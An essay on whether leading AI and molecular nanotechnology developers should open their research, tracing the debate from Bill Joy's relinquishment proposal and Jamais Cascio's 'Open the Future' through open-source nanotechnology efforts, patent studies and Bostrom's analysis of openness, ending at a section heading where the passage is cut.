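# Should leading AI and nanotechnology developers open their research?

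## What was proposed, and what does it mean to open research?

Scientists usually publish their findings so that others can check and build on them. People in technology policy have long disagreed about whether developers of dangerous technologies should do the same. Around 2000, the dispute came to centre on artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Some technologists wanted to restrict the knowledge itself, while others wanted to share it with everyone because they believed that people who understand a dangerous technology can better defend themselves against it.

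The American futurist Jamais Cascio made the second case in a short essay, *Open the Future* (2004). He asked the developers of these technologies to open their research to the public, and suggested that early successes could start a "virtuous cycle" of growing support. Proposals of this kind meet two main objections. Malicious people, groups or states could use published research to do harm. Publishing also helps rivals catch up, which may push both the developer and its rivals to cut corners on safety.

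### Joy's warning

Cascio was answering Bill Joy, whose essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" called for closing off certain knowledge. *Wired* magazine published the essay in April 2000, and it drew attention partly because of who Joy was. He was a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he had earlier made his name by leading the design of the operating system Berkeley Unix. Dixon (2000) points out in *Manifest Technology* that Berkeley Unix became a standard in universities because it was open source, meaning its licence let anyone read, use, change and share the code.

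In *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, the text of a 1999 talk that he expanded into the article, Joy (2000) observed that the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction often needed large operations such as uranium processing, or specialised facilities that few people had. He worried that the new technologies would be small, portable and within reach of small groups. The article named genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (under which Joy included intelligent machines). The reporter John Markoff (2000) quoted its central sentence: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them."

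The other step in Joy's argument was self-replication. A factory has to build each bomb and someone has to detonate it, but an engineered virus copies itself. One person can therefore do damage far out of proportion to the effort, and nobody can recall the virus. Joy called the combination "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Nanotechnology was the least familiar item on the list. Much of the field is materials science and chemistry at a very small scale, but Joy and Cascio meant molecular nanotechnology, sometimes called molecular manufacturing, which would use molecular machines to build products by placing molecules precisely. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Its central device is the "assembler", a molecule-sized machine that would build structures piece by piece and could copy itself if designed to. Assemblers might bring cheap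 solar power, stronger immune systems and a nearly complete cleanup of the environment. They might also escape control and consume living matter as they multiplied, a scenario known as "gray goo". *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) cites an estimate by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that such machines could eat the Earth's biomass in about a week, along with his finding that they would more likely starve, burn themselves up or spread slowly enough for people to respond. Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers quite likely within twenty years. That period ended in 2020 without one, so the debate over opening molecular nanotechnology still concerns designs, simulations and laboratory methods rather than working machines.

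Joy proposed "relinquishment", which he explained as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Markoff reports that Joy cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent, and that he expected verification to depend on scientists adopting strict codes of ethics. Joy was less sure how to put relinquishment into practice. In an interview for Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he said that people's actions, the information or the tools had to be restricted. He raised the idea of unpublished patents but conceded that secret patents could make matters worse.

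His later proposals were more specific and bear directly on publication. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy in NYT require insurance for risky research* quotes him as wanting science guilds with the authority to limit access to dangerous ideas, and mandatory catastrophe insurance for firms whose research their peers consider risky. In 2005 he and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is usually enthusiastic about new technology, jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome, which they considered a recipe for bioterrorism.

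### The debate of April 2000

Cascio debated Joy the month the *Wired* article appeared, and recalls him calling for "a top-down, international regime" to control the development of "knowledge-enabled" technologies like AI and nanotechnology, with explicit parallels to nuclear weapons. Reporters that spring recorded a weaker position. Castillo's *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects* reports that Joy "stopped short of proposing a governing body" in a speech at Harvard in May. When Salon asked him whether an international body should control the technology, he gave seven reasons why regulation would be harder than it had been for nuclear weapons. Hughes, however, reads the article as asking all nations to renounce the research, so Cascio did not invent the international element. Joy may have gone further in the debate than he did elsewhere.

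Cascio's objection applies to either version. He argued that attempts to control powerful technologies drive the work underground rather than stopping it, into secretive government agencies, political movements and global corporations that answer to nobody. His examples were the National Security Agency (the American electronic intelligence service), the agricultural company Monsanto and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He also thought any treaty would fail because no nation would risk letting an opponent get ahead.

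Cascio alludes to a real case here, which Hughes recounts. After the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their weapons programmes. The treaty failed to stop them, though the Soviet programme was under way well before it was signed. The episode does not establish whether publishing the research would have made anyone safer. Hughes concludes from it that transnational agencies are needed, with powers of inspection and enforcement that include reviewing some research before publication. He rejects relinquishment, partly because a ban on dangerous research would also stop work on vaccines and detectors.

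Much of the disagreement between Joy and Cascio comes from whom each feared. Joy told Salon that he was not worried about commercial companies. He said a world in which many firms hold disastrous technology would be difficult to manage but "not inconceivable", while a world in which every person holds it was inconceivable. Cascio feared the firms and agencies, and thought the public was the best check on them. Both men started from the premise that knowledge makes these technologies powerful, but Joy concluded that fewer people should have that knowledge and Cascio concluded that everyone should.

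Before Cascio, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued for openness in "The Weapon of Openness", a 1989 essay published with the Foresight Institute, an organisation that prepares society for nanotechnology. According to the summary in *Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness*, he held that secrecy does more harm than good in the long run, even between adversaries, so that open societies end up with the better technology. Foresight Institute's *New York Times looks at abuse of nanotechnology* relates that Drexler, who chaired the institute, at first thought it best never to mention the technology's dangers, for fear of giving terrorists ideas, but soon realised that others could think of the same abuses. The institute still favoured openness after the attacks of September 11, 2001, calling it "the safest strategy" in The Kurzweil Library's *Nanotechnology*. It also published Bryan Bruns's proposal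 to develop nanotechnology by open-source methods, which Linux Today's *Two on Open Source Nanotechnology* brought to programmers' attention.

### Cascio's argument

*No Time for the Singularity* (Fernhout, 2009) quotes a headnote in which Cascio explains that he wrote the essay in November 2002 and revised it in February 2003 for the last issue of *Whole Earth Review*, which never appeared. The issue's theme was the "singularity", a point in the near future when change becomes so fast that people living before it could not comprehend the lives of people after it. Cascio wanted to make such an event safe and democratic. His argument has four premises, though he does not number them.

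1. *Restriction fails against determined groups.* Even moderately sophisticated groups can do cutting-edge development, so those who wish to do harm will get the technology however hard governments try to keep it from them.
2. *Knowledge also enables defence.* If understanding a technology is enough to misuse it, the same understanding lets others detect the misuse and respond. Knowledge also grows faster as it spreads.
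3. *Many reviewers find flaws faster than a few.* Cascio's precedent is open-source software, whose many developers he credits with a "demonstrably better job" of resisting attack than company programmers who have market share, liability and trade secrets to think about.
4. *Transparency restrains monopoly and abuse.* When people around the world can read the plans, a developer finds it harder to hide what a technology implies, or to oversell it. Monopolies form less easily, and cheaters run a greater risk of discovery.

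These are not equally well supported. The third has a working example behind it, although Cascio cites no study for the word "demonstrably". His other examples show only that a crowd can help with defence. In Folding@Home, tens of thousands of volunteers lent their computers to simulate how proteins fold. In "CivilDefense@Home", a system Cascio imagined, air monitors would send their readings to millions of home computers, which would look for biological agents faster than a few overloaded supercomputers could. Any biotechnology researcher could then download the results and start on countermeasures. In both cases the volunteers mostly supply processor time. They need not understand the science, and nobody has to publish instructions for making anything dangerous, so a government could accept their help and still keep its most dangerous research closed.

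The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Joy rejected outright. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he says that offence has the advantage because "defense has to be perfect", since a population would have to stop every engineered virus, including kinds that nobody has seen before. Cascio compares the new technologies to computer viruses, which users can stop by finding the flaw and repairing it. The comparison is fair for software but much weaker for disease, since nobody can send out a repair for the human immune system overnight. Which man is right depends on the offence-defence balance, or whether a given piece of knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. There is no reason to expect the same answer for a computer program, a pathogen and an assembler.

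Cascio expects opponents to object that terrorists and dictators will use shared information to build weapons, and he concedes that "They will". But he adds that they already do so under the existing restrictions, and that an open approach also produces millions of people who understand the danger and want to help. In the terms of later debates, he is arguing that the marginal risk is small, meaning that a release adds little harm beyond what people could already do without it.

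Only the first premise supports that claim, and it has to hold in a strong form. If restriction merely delays some attackers, or stops only the less able ones, then publication does add harm, and the gain in defence has to outweigh it. Cascio believes it will, and says open code may help only "a few minor sociopaths" to write new viruses. But Joy's whole argument was that self-replication lets even a minor attacker do great damage.

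### The first steps and the virtuous cycle

Cascio did not expect a fully open world to arrive soon, and he proposed five places to start. Governments should lift the limits they placed on academic discussion and publication after September 2001. Public institutions should use open-source software, above all for electronic voting. Publicly funded research should go into the public domain. Copyright and other intellectual property law should reward invention without granting companies windfalls that last a century or more. Finally, the developers of the powerful technologies should open their research.

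He called this last one "in many ways, the critical step", and it is the only one of the five that depends on the choices of private developers. In support, he mentioned a growing "open source biotechnology" movement and unnamed "key figures" in nanotechnology and AI who had spoken of wanting to keep their work open. He added, in a single sentence, that opening research could start a virtuous cycle, with early successes bringing in "more participants, more research, and greater influence over policy".

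Cascio offers no evidence for this sentence, which combines several claims. Somebody has to open their research and succeed, though he does not say what would count as success. The success has to attract people, and they have to produce research that would not otherwise exist. The larger group then has to gain a hearing from governments. For the process to be a cycle, that influence must lead to more openness, a step he does not state. Any of these claims could fail while the others held. For instance, a project might attract many users who contribute nothing, or a movement might win influence and use it for something else.

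Cascio argues that bans will fail because no nation will let a rival gain a decisive lead. The same motive gives whoever is ahead a reason not to publish, a problem he does not address. If his argument against treaties holds, it is unclear why a leading developer, or the government behind it, would open its research voluntarily.

### From open research to open decisions

Three years later, in 2007, Cascio returned to the subject in a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The text, which is on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives a new argument for openness. Cascio says software is inherently political because it reflects the choices and biases of the people who write it. The first machines with human-level intelligence or beyond would also carry their makers' biases, and the danger is in not being able to see them. When the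 makers say they have everyone's best interests in mind, the public needs a way to find out whether the makers share its idea of those interests. He therefore argues that trust requires transparency, which in turn requires openness.

He therefore made two proposals. The minimum was an "open access" singularity, which meant widening the conversation beyond a self-selected group of technologists and philosophers. He told the audience that talk of friendly AI would be meaningless if only the few hundred people in the room decided what it meant. He preferred to go further and "open source" the singularity, so that millions of collaborators could examine the software and models and help to create them. He admitted that he did not know how to democratise the process.

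The talk repeats the essay's defence argument, and this time Cascio says that it is "not simply speculation". He cites digital security and the international response to SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003. The SARS case only partly supports him. Sharing information helped people fight a natural virus, but no adversary was using the same information to make the virus worse, which is the situation he and Joy disagreed about.

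Open access to the discussion and open access to the software are separate demands. A company could consult the public widely about its aims while keeping all its code private, or release all its code without asking anyone how the technology should develop.

### What a developer can open

Cascio uses "research", "source code", "plans", "tools" and information about how technologies work almost interchangeably. This hardly matters in a call to action, but it matters a good deal when judging the proposal. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and argued that these have different consequences. AI developers have since also had to decide whether to release a trained model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during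 training and determine how the model behaves.

| What a developer opens | What outsiders can then do |
|---|---|
| Scientific ideas | Understand a method and reproduce it, given the skill and equipment |
| Source code | Read, run and alter a program, and look for its flaws |
| Data | Check what a model learned from, or train another one |
| Model weights | Run and modify a finished model without paying to train it |
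| Safety methods | Test and adopt ways of preventing accidents and misuse |
| Capabilities | Learn what a system can do, and prepare for it |
| Goals and plans | Judge where the developer is heading, and object |

Three terms for these releases are easy to confuse. *Open publication* means making research results, methods or designs available to anyone. *Open source* means the licence lets anyone use, change and share the software or design. A model has *open weights* if anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, though its training data and methods may stay private. Open weights give outsiders less to study than full open source would, but more to use than a scientific paper does, because they provide a working system rather than a description.

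Each kind of openness is also a matter of degree. Bostrom describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions" and imagines an extreme case, a laboratory with cameras and microphones always on so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings. The large AI companies of 2017 were much less open. They presented papers at conferences and sometimes released the code too. A developer can also delay publication, publish only part of its work, or choose who sees it. Hughes mentions a proposal to let only vetted engineers see the source code of a "nanofactory", a machine for molecular manufacturing. Selective disclosure means withholding some kinds of information or sharing them only with some people.

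Bostrom tentatively judged that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good for both present and future generations. He had more doubts about openness on source code, science and perhaps capabilities, because it could worsen a racing dynamic, in which developers cut safety work for fear of losing their lead.

Cascio's premises also call for different kinds of openness. Reviewers looking for flaws in a system need the code, the data or the weights. Defenders mainly need to know what a technology can do and which countermeasures work, though some countermeasures may require the full method. A public that wants to restrain monopoly and abuse needs the goals, the plans and an honest account of capabilities. A developer could therefore largely satisfy the fourth premise while keeping its code and weights private. Bostrom favours something close to this, a partial openness that lets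 outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise an organisation's plans. Cascio would presumably call that a half-measure, though he also wrote that half-measures are better than a total clampdown.

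## What happened when nanotechnologists tried open development?

Some supporters of molecular nanotechnology began sharing their work years before Cascio wrote, providing an early test of the case for openness. In January 1995 Sean Jackson suggested in an online discussion group that designers of molecular machines share their ideas under the licences already used for free software. The sociologist Bryan Bruns developed the suggestion into a full proposal for the Foresight Institute, whose executive director, Christine Peterson, is credited with coining the term "open source". Bruns wrote the proposal much as he wanted nanotechnologists to work. He posted a draft in September 2000, readers of the programmers' site Slashdot discussed it in October, and he revised it into 2001 as comments came in.

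### Bruns's safety case

Bruns assumed, as he thought most writers on the subject did, that good design could make nanotechnology safe in ordinary use, that nobody could keep the technology secret for long, and that people would need defences against weapons made with it.

Bruns's argument depends mostly on the premise that secrecy will fail. If spies, reverse engineers and ordinary scientific progress will spread the knowledge anyway, then open sourcing, he wrote, "would not create a new kind of threat". Cascio later argued much the same, but Bruns was more careful about the risks. He conceded that openness might spread the information sooner, so that more people could misuse it, and might make safety features easier to bypass or remove.

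In response, Bruns proposed combining several safeguards, beginning with peer review. Anyone can read a published design, check that it includes the proper precautions and report faults, and he hoped this would make nanotechnology as dependable as the open versions of Unix. Licences would add some pressure by requiring every modified version to comply with safety guidelines. The servers hosting the software would carry only compliant versions, so anyone who wanted an unsafe tool would have to build it without the community's help.

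Other safeguards would be physical. The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which an assembler has no instructions of its own and works only while an outside computer sends them. Its designers can also make it depend on an "artificial vitamin", a substance that does not occur in nature. An assembler that escaped would have neither instructions nor the vitamin, and would stop working. To turn it into a weapon, someone would have to add an onboard computer and find a way to make or replace the vitamin. Bruns thought this would be difficult enough to make other weapons more attractive, especially to small groups without much money.

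Bruns also suggested running open programs on a closed core. Anyone could write and share designs for products, while the assembler's hardware and control software might stay private. The core would check that a program was authentic before running it, and could report the machine's location and output.

Peer review and licences deal mainly with accidents, since a terrorist would ignore a licence. The physical safeguards address misuse, but they work because misuse then requires expertise that most attackers lack. Bruns saw this, and twice added the condition that advanced artificial intelligence not be available. That was a reasonable assumption in 2001, but AI systems now do much expert technical work.

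If nobody can keep nanotechnology secret for long, nobody can keep the closed core secret for long either. Bruns could reply that a delay is worth having, and he would probably be right, but then his argument has the same weakness as Cascio's claim that publishing adds little harm. The system Bruns sketched is a form of selective disclosure that withholds the assembler, which is what worried Joy.

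Drexler had proposed defending against deliberate attack with "active shields", machines that would protect the environment somewhat as an immune system protects the body. Bruns expected open development to improve these shields by drawing on more people's ideas. He judged that in computer viruses and cryptography, shared information usually helps defenders more than attackers. But he thought it "far too early to know for sure" whether the same would hold for nanoweapons, and suggested using open and closed defences together.

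### International control and the Foresight Guidelines

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group that Chris Phoenix co-founded, agreed that the technology was coming but wanted an international body to control it. KurzweilAI's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) summarises an August 2003 article in which Phoenix had "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades and thought it might take only ten years. The dangers he listed included an unstable arms race, terrorism and a black market in nanofactories.

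That October, the group formally proposed a global body to administer molecular nanotechnology. In the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), its executive director, Mike Treder, said the world did not need such a body yet but that creating one would take time. His main worry, according to KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), was that somebody could make dangerous weapons covertly or in large quantities. Phoenix later gave the arithmetic behind this worry in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). A factory that can copy itself in a day becomes two factories after one day, four after two, and 2^30, or about a billion, after thirty. An inspector who misses one hidden factory may therefore have very little time to correct the mistake.

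Treder admitted that designing the body would be extremely difficult and that getting governments to adopt it would be even harder. In a later IEET essay, *Nanotechnology and the Potential for Global Governance*, he had become cautiously optimistic but was still asking how anyone could set up a "single, trustworthy, international administration".

By 2014 Phoenix had changed his mind about how the technology should develop. He told GiveWell that it would be safer for hobbyists and academics to build it publicly, piece by piece, than for a government to build it in a secret programme like the Manhattan Project. The public route would have no military component, and it would give society time to adjust. It would also reduce the chance of one country gaining a decisive lead, which might tempt that country or a frightened rival to strike first.

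Phoenix agreed with Joy that nanofactories would make attack much easier than defence. He still came round to something like Cascio's policy, because a war between states worried him more than a lone attacker. But he wanted a group of experts to consider first whether the technology was too dangerous for the public route.

Cascio had his own doubts when he wrote a set of scenarios for the Center. One scenario, which the Foresight Institute quotes, is called "Open Source Heaven/Open Source Apocalypse", because widespread knowledge might either help people respond to threats or let angry individuals cause destruction without warning. He leaned towards the hopeful version, but accepted that humanity would not last long if everyone knew how to build a device that could destroy the planet, and that some accounts of advanced molecular manufacturing come close to describing such a device.

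Foresight favoured openness, yet its safety rules called for limits on access. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, traces the rules to a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The participants' precedent was the guidelines that biologists had followed for genetic engineering since the 1970s. Joy joined a discussion in May 2000, and the next version included his idea of compulsory insurance.

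*Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003) quotes several technical rules from the Guidelines. Artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designs should limit the spread of replicating systems and make them traceable. Under another rule, developers should, whenever possible, share the capability for molecular manufacturing only with "responsible actors" who have agreed to use the Guidelines, though anyone could have the finished products.

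That last rule is hard to reconcile with open source. Reynolds, a law professor who had taken part in the workshop, thought open-source methods might produce systems that resist abuse, but he recognised that they "may conflict to some degree with other control approaches". Bruns had hoped to avoid this conflict by writing the Guidelines into the licence. Such a licence may be sensible, but it is no longer open to everyone because it excludes people who reject the Guidelines.

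The Guidelines were voluntary. By 2006 Jacobstein had rewritten them as scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. He opposed a ban, arguing that even one that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. Voluntary rules have the same weakness, and Jacobstein acknowledged that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. He thought active monitoring and an "immune system" might then be necessary.

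### The fourth plane

In December 2001 Drexler wrote to Foresight's members that the attacks of September 11 had "validated" the institute's support for openness. In the letter, which The Kurzweil Library reprinted, he cited the passengers on the fourth hijacked plane, who shared information about the threat, worked out a response together and carried it out as unpaid volunteers. He wrote that they had taken under two hours to solve the problem of airliners hitting buildings, and had done it "open source style".

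The example supports a narrower claim than his. The passengers saved lives on the ground because they knew what the hijackers intended. A policy of warning the public about dangers while withholding methods, such as instructions for hijacking a plane, would have served them just as well.

The defence also formed only after the other three planes had crashed, and Drexler himself noted that earlier information might have saved the passengers too. People can learn from a first attack when its damage is limited. But Joy feared self-replicating weapons, where the first successful attack might leave nobody able to learn from it.

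Drexler was writing to raise money, with a $35,000 matching grant on offer, which may help explain why he concluded that the attacks had confirmed so many of Foresight's existing positions. But he admitted that the Guidelines "primarily address accidents" and that Foresight had yet to make a serious start on preventing deliberate abuse.

### What the open projects produced

Bruns also surveyed existing open projects. The most active was NanoCAD, a free program for designing molecular machines. About 45 people sent 1,134 messages to its mailing list between October 1995 and August 2000, or roughly twenty a month. Bruns called this "significant but not large".

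The other projects did worse. OpenChem, a design program that members of the NanoCAD list had discussed, was no longer active. Zyvex, a company that wanted to build assemblers, gave away a program, DiamondCAD, and invited outsiders to send in changes, but its web page showed no sign that anyone had. None of the projects aimed at molecular nanotechnology had yet "taken off", in Bruns's phrase.

The cost of equipment was part of the problem. Bruns noted that open-source software had flourished in the 1990s partly because programmers could afford powerful computers. A nanotechnologist needed something like an atomic force microscope, which cost far more than a hobbyist could afford. One project to build a scanning tunnelling microscope at home for under $1,000 seemed to have died, and another hoped to do it for under $100. Without such tools, volunteers could draw molecular gears on a screen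 but couldn't test whether they worked.

RasMol, a program for viewing molecules, was the success in Bruns's survey. Roger Sayle began it as an undergraduate project in 1989 and gave it away on the internet in 1993, and people at more than 15,000 sites came to use it. But he had put the code in the public domain, which let companies build commercial products on it and keep their improvements private while taking in his later ones. Sayle told Bruns that he should have chosen a licence that required people to share their changes.

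RasMol shows that people in neighbouring sciences would adopt open software in large numbers when it was immediately useful. It also shows how the virtuous cycle can break after a success. Openness brought in thousands of users, but much of the work they prompted went into closed products. A stricter licence could have prevented some of that, so the results of openness depend partly on which kind a developer chooses.

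Companies showed little interest in open development. Bruns found 34 companies that worked on nanotechnology and had usable information online. Seventeen made materials such as powders and nanotubes, thirteen mainly sold equipment or research services, and four had strategies closely related to assemblers. None had a business model that emphasised open source. Bruns attributed this partly to US policy, which encouraged researchers to patent publicly funded work.

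Others tried again later. Foresight Institute's *Will open source work for nanotechnology?* describes a website that Stephen Steiner, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned for sharing material such as software to control the furnaces that grow carbon nanotubes. His aim was open source for laboratory nanotechnology, which is much more modest than an open assembler.

### Patents and publications

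For ordinary nanotechnology, the debate about openness has mostly concerned speed rather than safety. In *Physics*, a comment article in *Nature*, Pearce (2012) urged scientists to make nanotechnology research open source. Pearce (2013) makes the argument more fully in *Open-source nanotechnology*, where he blames a "patent thicket" of overlapping claims that forces anyone developing a complex product to negotiate with many owners. He traces the problem partly to the Bayh-Dole Act, a 1980 US law that lets universities patent the results of federally funded research. In his view, the law allowed universities to restrict access to the field's basic discoveries from the start.

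The patent thicket may be less of an obstacle than it looks. The US patent office had granted more than 30,000 nanotechnology patents by 2012, but Ouellette (2015), in *Economic growth and breakthrough innovations*, found "little evidence of actual patent thicket problems so far". She suggested that companies might be licensing patents from one another more easily than critics had predicted, or that the market might still be too young for the conflicts to appear. If the market is still too young, Pearce's warning could yet prove right.

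A patent is also a form of open publication, since the inventor has to describe the invention to get one. Companies that rely on trade secrets disclose less. Ouellette reports a survey of 211 nanotechnology researchers in which 64% had read patents, and 60% of those who read them for scientific reasons found useful technical information. But 62% of the readers thought the patents did not give enough detail for a researcher to recreate the invention.

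One developer also cannot keep a whole field open. The Manchester physicists who in 2004 isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, showed little interest in patenting their discoveries. But by February 2013 there were 8,416 published patent applications related to the material, many from Korean and Chinese companies and universities.

There is some evidence that openness benefits the firms that practise it. In *Openness vs. secrecy in nanotechnology*, McMillan (2010) used a nanotechnology database to compare companies' scientific publications with their patents. He found that publishing was a "very significant predictor" of patenting and concluded that firms would probably be wise to publish more.

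A correlation is not enough to support that conclusion. Firms with more or better scientists tend to produce more papers and more patents, whether or not publishing helps them invent. Patents may also lead to papers, because firms can publish freely once a patent protects the result. Patents are an odd measure of success for Cascio's purposes, since they give the owner a right to exclude others. McMillan's finding suggests that firms can combine publication with private control, but it does not show that giving up that control would have produced more research.

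### Influence in Washington

Advocates of molecular nanotechnology did get to address policymakers. Christine Peterson, by then Foresight's president, and Ray Kurzweil were two of the four witnesses at an April 2003 hearing of the House Committee on Science, published as *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). The committee's briefing paper described Joy's article and mentioned Foresight's guidelines. Its questions for Peterson covered subjects such as workforce skills, obstacles to adoption and the role of the private sector, but none was about open development.

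Most of all, the advocates wanted Congress to order a study of whether molecular manufacturing was possible, and the House version of the nanotechnology bill included one. According to the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce* (2003), even sceptics thought this fair, since it would let the advocates make their case or drop it. U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly", the process by which molecules arrange themselves into structures. Chemists already knew that this happens, so the question was much less interesting. Rawstern (2003), the editor of the news site Nanotechnology Now, published a complaint that the Act "deliberately excludes" molecular nanotechnology.

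Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, defended the change. In Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he says that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Phoenix told GiveWell that industry leaders had another motive, the fear that talk of the risks would lead policymakers to cut funding for nanotechnology in general. Phoenix was on the losing side, so his account should be read with some caution, but the leaders did have a lot of funding to lose, since the Act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years.

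The advocates got some of what they wanted. The U.S. Congress ordered a study of responsible development that would cover self-replicating machines, their release into nature and defensive technologies. These were Foresight's concerns, though Joy's article and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* had made them famous too. The Act also required the programme to share its research on ethical and environmental issues widely and to hold public discussions, such as citizens' panels. These measures resemble the broader conversation that Cascio later asked for, but they fall far short of opening designs.

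Cascio expected openness to bring influence, but the advocates seem to have lost some by being candid about the dangers. Jacobstein similarly reports that the Guidelines' explicit discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult". However, the quarrel in Congress was about feasibility and risk, and nobody there rejected molecular manufacturing because its supporters wanted to share their designs.

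### Did openness fail, or did the technology not arrive?

The National Academy of Sciences gave molecular manufacturing only four pages in the review that Congress had ordered. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) reports that the reviewers identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but said that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve. They recommended funding experiments. An earlier report by Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, finding no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that the machines were possible.

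Little nanotechnology funding went to molecular manufacturing. The US government's 2015 budget gave its nanotechnology programme more than $1.5 billion, while Phoenix estimated in 2014 that the world was spending about $1 million a year on molecular manufacturing, assuming there was no secret project. Foresight's revenue in 2013 was $814,135. Open Philanthropy found no focused effort to develop the technology, although scientists with other goals were doing relevant work, such as folding DNA into chosen shapes and moving single atoms with microscopes.

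As of December 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a nanofactory. Phoenix's shortest forecast ran out in 2013, and his longest runs to 2033. The laboratory methods have continued to develop, but they are still far from a machine that can build large products to order and copy itself.

Most of the evidence suggests that Cascio's virtuous cycle stalled because the technology did not arrive. The cycle begins with an early success, which open molecular nanotechnology never had. RasMol and NanoCAD were both freely available programs for working with molecules, but thousands of scientists adopted RasMol because they could use it in their existing work. The companies that hoped to profit from assemblers have not produced one either, so openness was evidently not the reason for the failure.

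This partly excuses openness, but it also exposes a gap in Cascio's account. He describes what should follow a success but doesn't explain how sharing would produce one when the main obstacles are difficult science and expensive equipment. The safety argument remains almost entirely untested, because no one has had an assembler to misuse and Bruns's safeguards have never had to stop anyone.

A larger open effort might still have brought the technology closer. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that progress had stalled because researchers did not agree on whether the goal was feasible or how to reach it, and a shared public programme might have helped with that. The physicist Richard Jones blamed the difficulty of the science. He estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field, roughly fifteen times the annual spending that Phoenix estimated. The 45 people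 on the NanoCAD list had nothing close to that funding, so their failure is weak evidence about which of the two was right.

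## Does publishing research attract more participants and produce more research?

Molecular nanotechnology never had an early success, so it was not a test of Cascio's virtuous cycle. AI has had many, and for years its leading companies published much of their research. AI is therefore a much better test of the first half of the cycle, in which successes attract participants who then produce more research.

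### A simple model of the cycle

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people work in an open field and each publishes 0.5 results a year. Each result attracts 0.3 newcomers, and 10% of the participants leave every year. In the first year, the group publishes 50 results, which attract 15 people, while 10 leave. The group grows by 5%, to 105, and at that rate it would double in about 14 years.

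Now suppose that the participants withhold half of their results. The 25 results they publish attract only 7.5 newcomers on average, 10 people still leave, and the group shrinks to 97.5. In general, if participants publish a share *s* of their results, a group of *N* people becomes

*N* × (1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × *s* − 0.1)

a year later. The cycle runs only while recruitment exceeds departures, which here means that *s* must be above two thirds. A field can therefore tip from growth into decline while it still publishes most of its work.

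The model assumes that every newcomer becomes a researcher. If only half of the 15 newcomers publish, the number of active researchers falls to 97.5, even though more people are involved in the field. This is the same number as if the group had withheld half its results. The model also assumes that people join only because of what they read. Many people enter AI for the money, so growth alone is not evidence that openness caused it.

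### Why openness could speed research up

When one laboratory adopts another's published algorithm, both can use it, and they don't have to solve the same problem separately. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), argues in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that nearly every major advance in the design of AI models came from published research. Landay's examples include the transformer, the design behind most language models. They show that researchers reuse what others publish, but not how long companies would have taken to find the same ideas alone. Such a list also omits any advances that companies have kept secret.

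Firms also have selfish reasons to take part, and Bostrom draws several from the economics of innovation. A firm that does original research gets better at understanding and using other people's research, an ability economists call "absorptive capacity". Rivals need time to copy an idea, so its originator has a head start even without a patent. A firm can also profit from a complementary product, one that becomes more valuable when the idea spreads. For example, a software company may give its program away and sell technical support.

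Researchers often want to publish, because papers and conference talks build their reputations with future employers. Bostrom thinks this motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. So a company that wants to hire them has a reason to allow publication, whether or not it cares about scientific progress.

### Why openness could slow research down

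The main economic objection is that firms pay for research partly because they expect to profit from exclusive use of the results. If everyone can use them, that profit shrinks and firms may invest less.

A law or strong social norm that pushes every developer towards openness lowers the whole industry's expected profit, and with it the incentive to do research. But if a single laboratory opens its work for altruistic reasons, other firms can still keep their own secrets, so they keep most of that incentive.

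In theory, even one laboratory that gives its research away can reduce the total amount of research. Bostrom cites a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which free innovation crowds out paid innovation. Firms competing with free innovations expect to earn less, so they cut their own research. If a philanthropist adds ten units of research and firms respond by cutting fifteen, the total falls by five. Saint-Paul gets this result only for some values of the model's parameters, and other economists have criticised the model.

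Bostrom tentatively concludes that a single developer would probably speed up progress by being more open, especially in theory and in methods of production, where the free work does not compete directly with a product on sale. He finds the effect of a general rule ambiguous. Cascio asked developers to open their research voluntarily, so Bostrom's more favourable conclusion applies to that appeal. Cascio's proposed changes to intellectual property law are closer to a general rule, and the case for them is less clear.

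### Why firms give models away

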